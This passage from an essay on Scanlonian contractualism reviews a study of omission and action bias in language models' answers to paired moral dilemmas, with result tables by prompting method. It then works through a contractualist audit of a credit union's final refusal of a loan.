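The contractualist character had to consider everyone who would be burdened by acting or by not acting, and choose the option whose grounds were "least reasonably rejectable overall". This instruction is a helpful reminder to look beyond whoever the question mentions first. But it makes rejectability a matter of degree, applies it to single acts instead of principles, and requires a yes or no even where Scanlon allows that there may be no answer.

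The tested models answered the questions without seeing this instruction, so their scores measure consistency, not skill at contractualism. The test covered eight models, several of them small or already old. On average, they answered no twice in 30 per cent of the dilemmas, yes twice in 6 per cent, and consistently in 64 per cent. A model that answered at random would be consistent half the time. Gemma 3 12B was consistent in 44 per cent, because it answered no to both questions in 55 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, 6 per cent, but the highest rate of action bias, 23 per cent.

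These rates apply to unusually difficult dilemmas. On a random sample of all the usable scenarios, the average rate of omission bias was about 17 per cent. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6 and 25 per cent on the difficult set.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of getting the eight models to think first.

| Instruction | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
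|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Imagining the reversed situation is close to the role-taking that Scanlon recommends, but it made the models much less consistent. Lee and colleagues suspect that giving a first answer causes this, because a model that starts with a cautious no then generates reasons for it. Stating a principle first is closer to Scanlon's procedure, although the principle could come from any moral theory. It reduced omission bias in six of the eight models, but in the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the rate from 49 to 90 per cent.

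### Consistent and wrong

Answering no to both versions of a dilemma is not always a mistake. In another of the dilemmas, you have hit a deer with your car, and you are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version he is waiting for your decision, and in the other he is about to kill the deer unless you stop him. You might reasonably decline both to ask him to kill it and to stop him. Stopping him would overrule a decision he has made, which he may object to, while not asking him overrules nobody.

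In the debt case, by contrast, your relative has the same claim to the money whether or not you have scheduled a transfer, and nobody else's reasons change either. So under contractualism, we can tell whether the wording should matter by asking whether it changes anyone's grounds for objecting, which a count of matching answers doesn't show.

Consistency doesn't show that a verdict is right, either. A model would be perfectly consistent about the rich relative whether it always told people to repay their debts or always told them to keep the money. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either acting or refraining is morally better. Their test can reveal a problem with a model's judgment, but a model could pass it while ignoring the same person's objection every time.

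### Auditing Leila's refusal

An audit of one decision can address these questions separately. The act is the credit union's *final* refusal of Leila's loan application without letting her explain the missed payment. Without the loan, she can't work for three weeks and loses £1,500.

The credit union has 10,000 members, who bear its losses. Suppose 600 applicants a year would ask for a review if it offered to hear explanations, and each review would cost £15. Reviewers would approve 200 loans, of which 20 would fail at a loss of £600 each. The reviews would cost £9,000 and the failed loans £12,000, for a total of £21,000, or £2.10 per member. If the credit union instead ignored missed payments, it would make 1,200 more loans and 360 would fail, which would cost £21.60 per member.

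The relevant standpoints are those of people who missed a payment for a reason that no longer applies, people who would struggle to repay, the other members, and the staff who would do the reviews.

| Principle | Permits the final refusal? | Strongest objection | Sufficient to reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lenders may finally refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year | Yes | People like Leila lose a loan they badly need and can't explain | Yes |
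| 2. Lenders may finally refuse anyone from a group that defaults more often than average | Yes | Reliable borrowers suffer for what others in the group do | Yes |
| 3. Lenders may refuse over a missed payment, but must consider any explanation | No | Each member pays £2.10 more a year | No |
| 4. Lenders may not consider missed payments | No | Members pay £21.60 more, and some borrowers take on debts they can't repay | Undecided |

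Under Scanlon's test, the final refusal is wrong because the only listed principles that permit it, 1 and 2, both have a "yes". The undecided entry for principle 4 makes no difference, because that principle doesn't permit the refusal.

| Line of the audit | What a program can verify | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The log shows one missed payment and a final refusal | Whether the description should mention the hospital |
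| Principles | Each one permits or forbids the refusal, as recorded | Whether the list is complete |
| Standpoints | The audit considers every listed standpoint under every principle | Who is missing |
| Objections | The costs come to £2.10 and £21.60 per member | Whether the estimates are realistic, and whether the objections are personal and generic |
| Sufficiency | Every entry reads "yes", "no" or "undecided" | Each "yes" and "no" |
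| Rule | The program applied the rule as written | Whether it is the right rule |
| Verdict | "Wrong" follows from the entries | Whether to trust entries that lead to it |

A program can also show how much the result depends on the disputed parts of the theory. If we compare individuals, Leila's £1,500 is far more than each member's £2.10. If we add up everyone's stakes, the members' £21,000 outweighs the stakes of the 180 successful borrowers only if each loan is worth less than about £117 to its borrower. If we judge ex ante, a member with a 2 per cent chance of being in Leila's position has an expected loss of £30, which is still more than £2.10. Sums of money are a poor measure of how strong people's reasons are, but all three comparisons favour the same conclusion, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between them.

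The list of principles is less secure. Suppose someone proposes a fifth, that lenders may give a final refusal to anyone who can easily get the same loan elsewhere on the same terms, and suppose Leila can. Her objection is then to the nuisance of filling in another form rather than the loss of three weeks' work. If that isn't sufficient, and nobody else has a better objection, the refusal was permissible after all. A program would recalculate the verdict correctly once somebody entered the new principle, but nothing in the original entries would have caused it to search for one.
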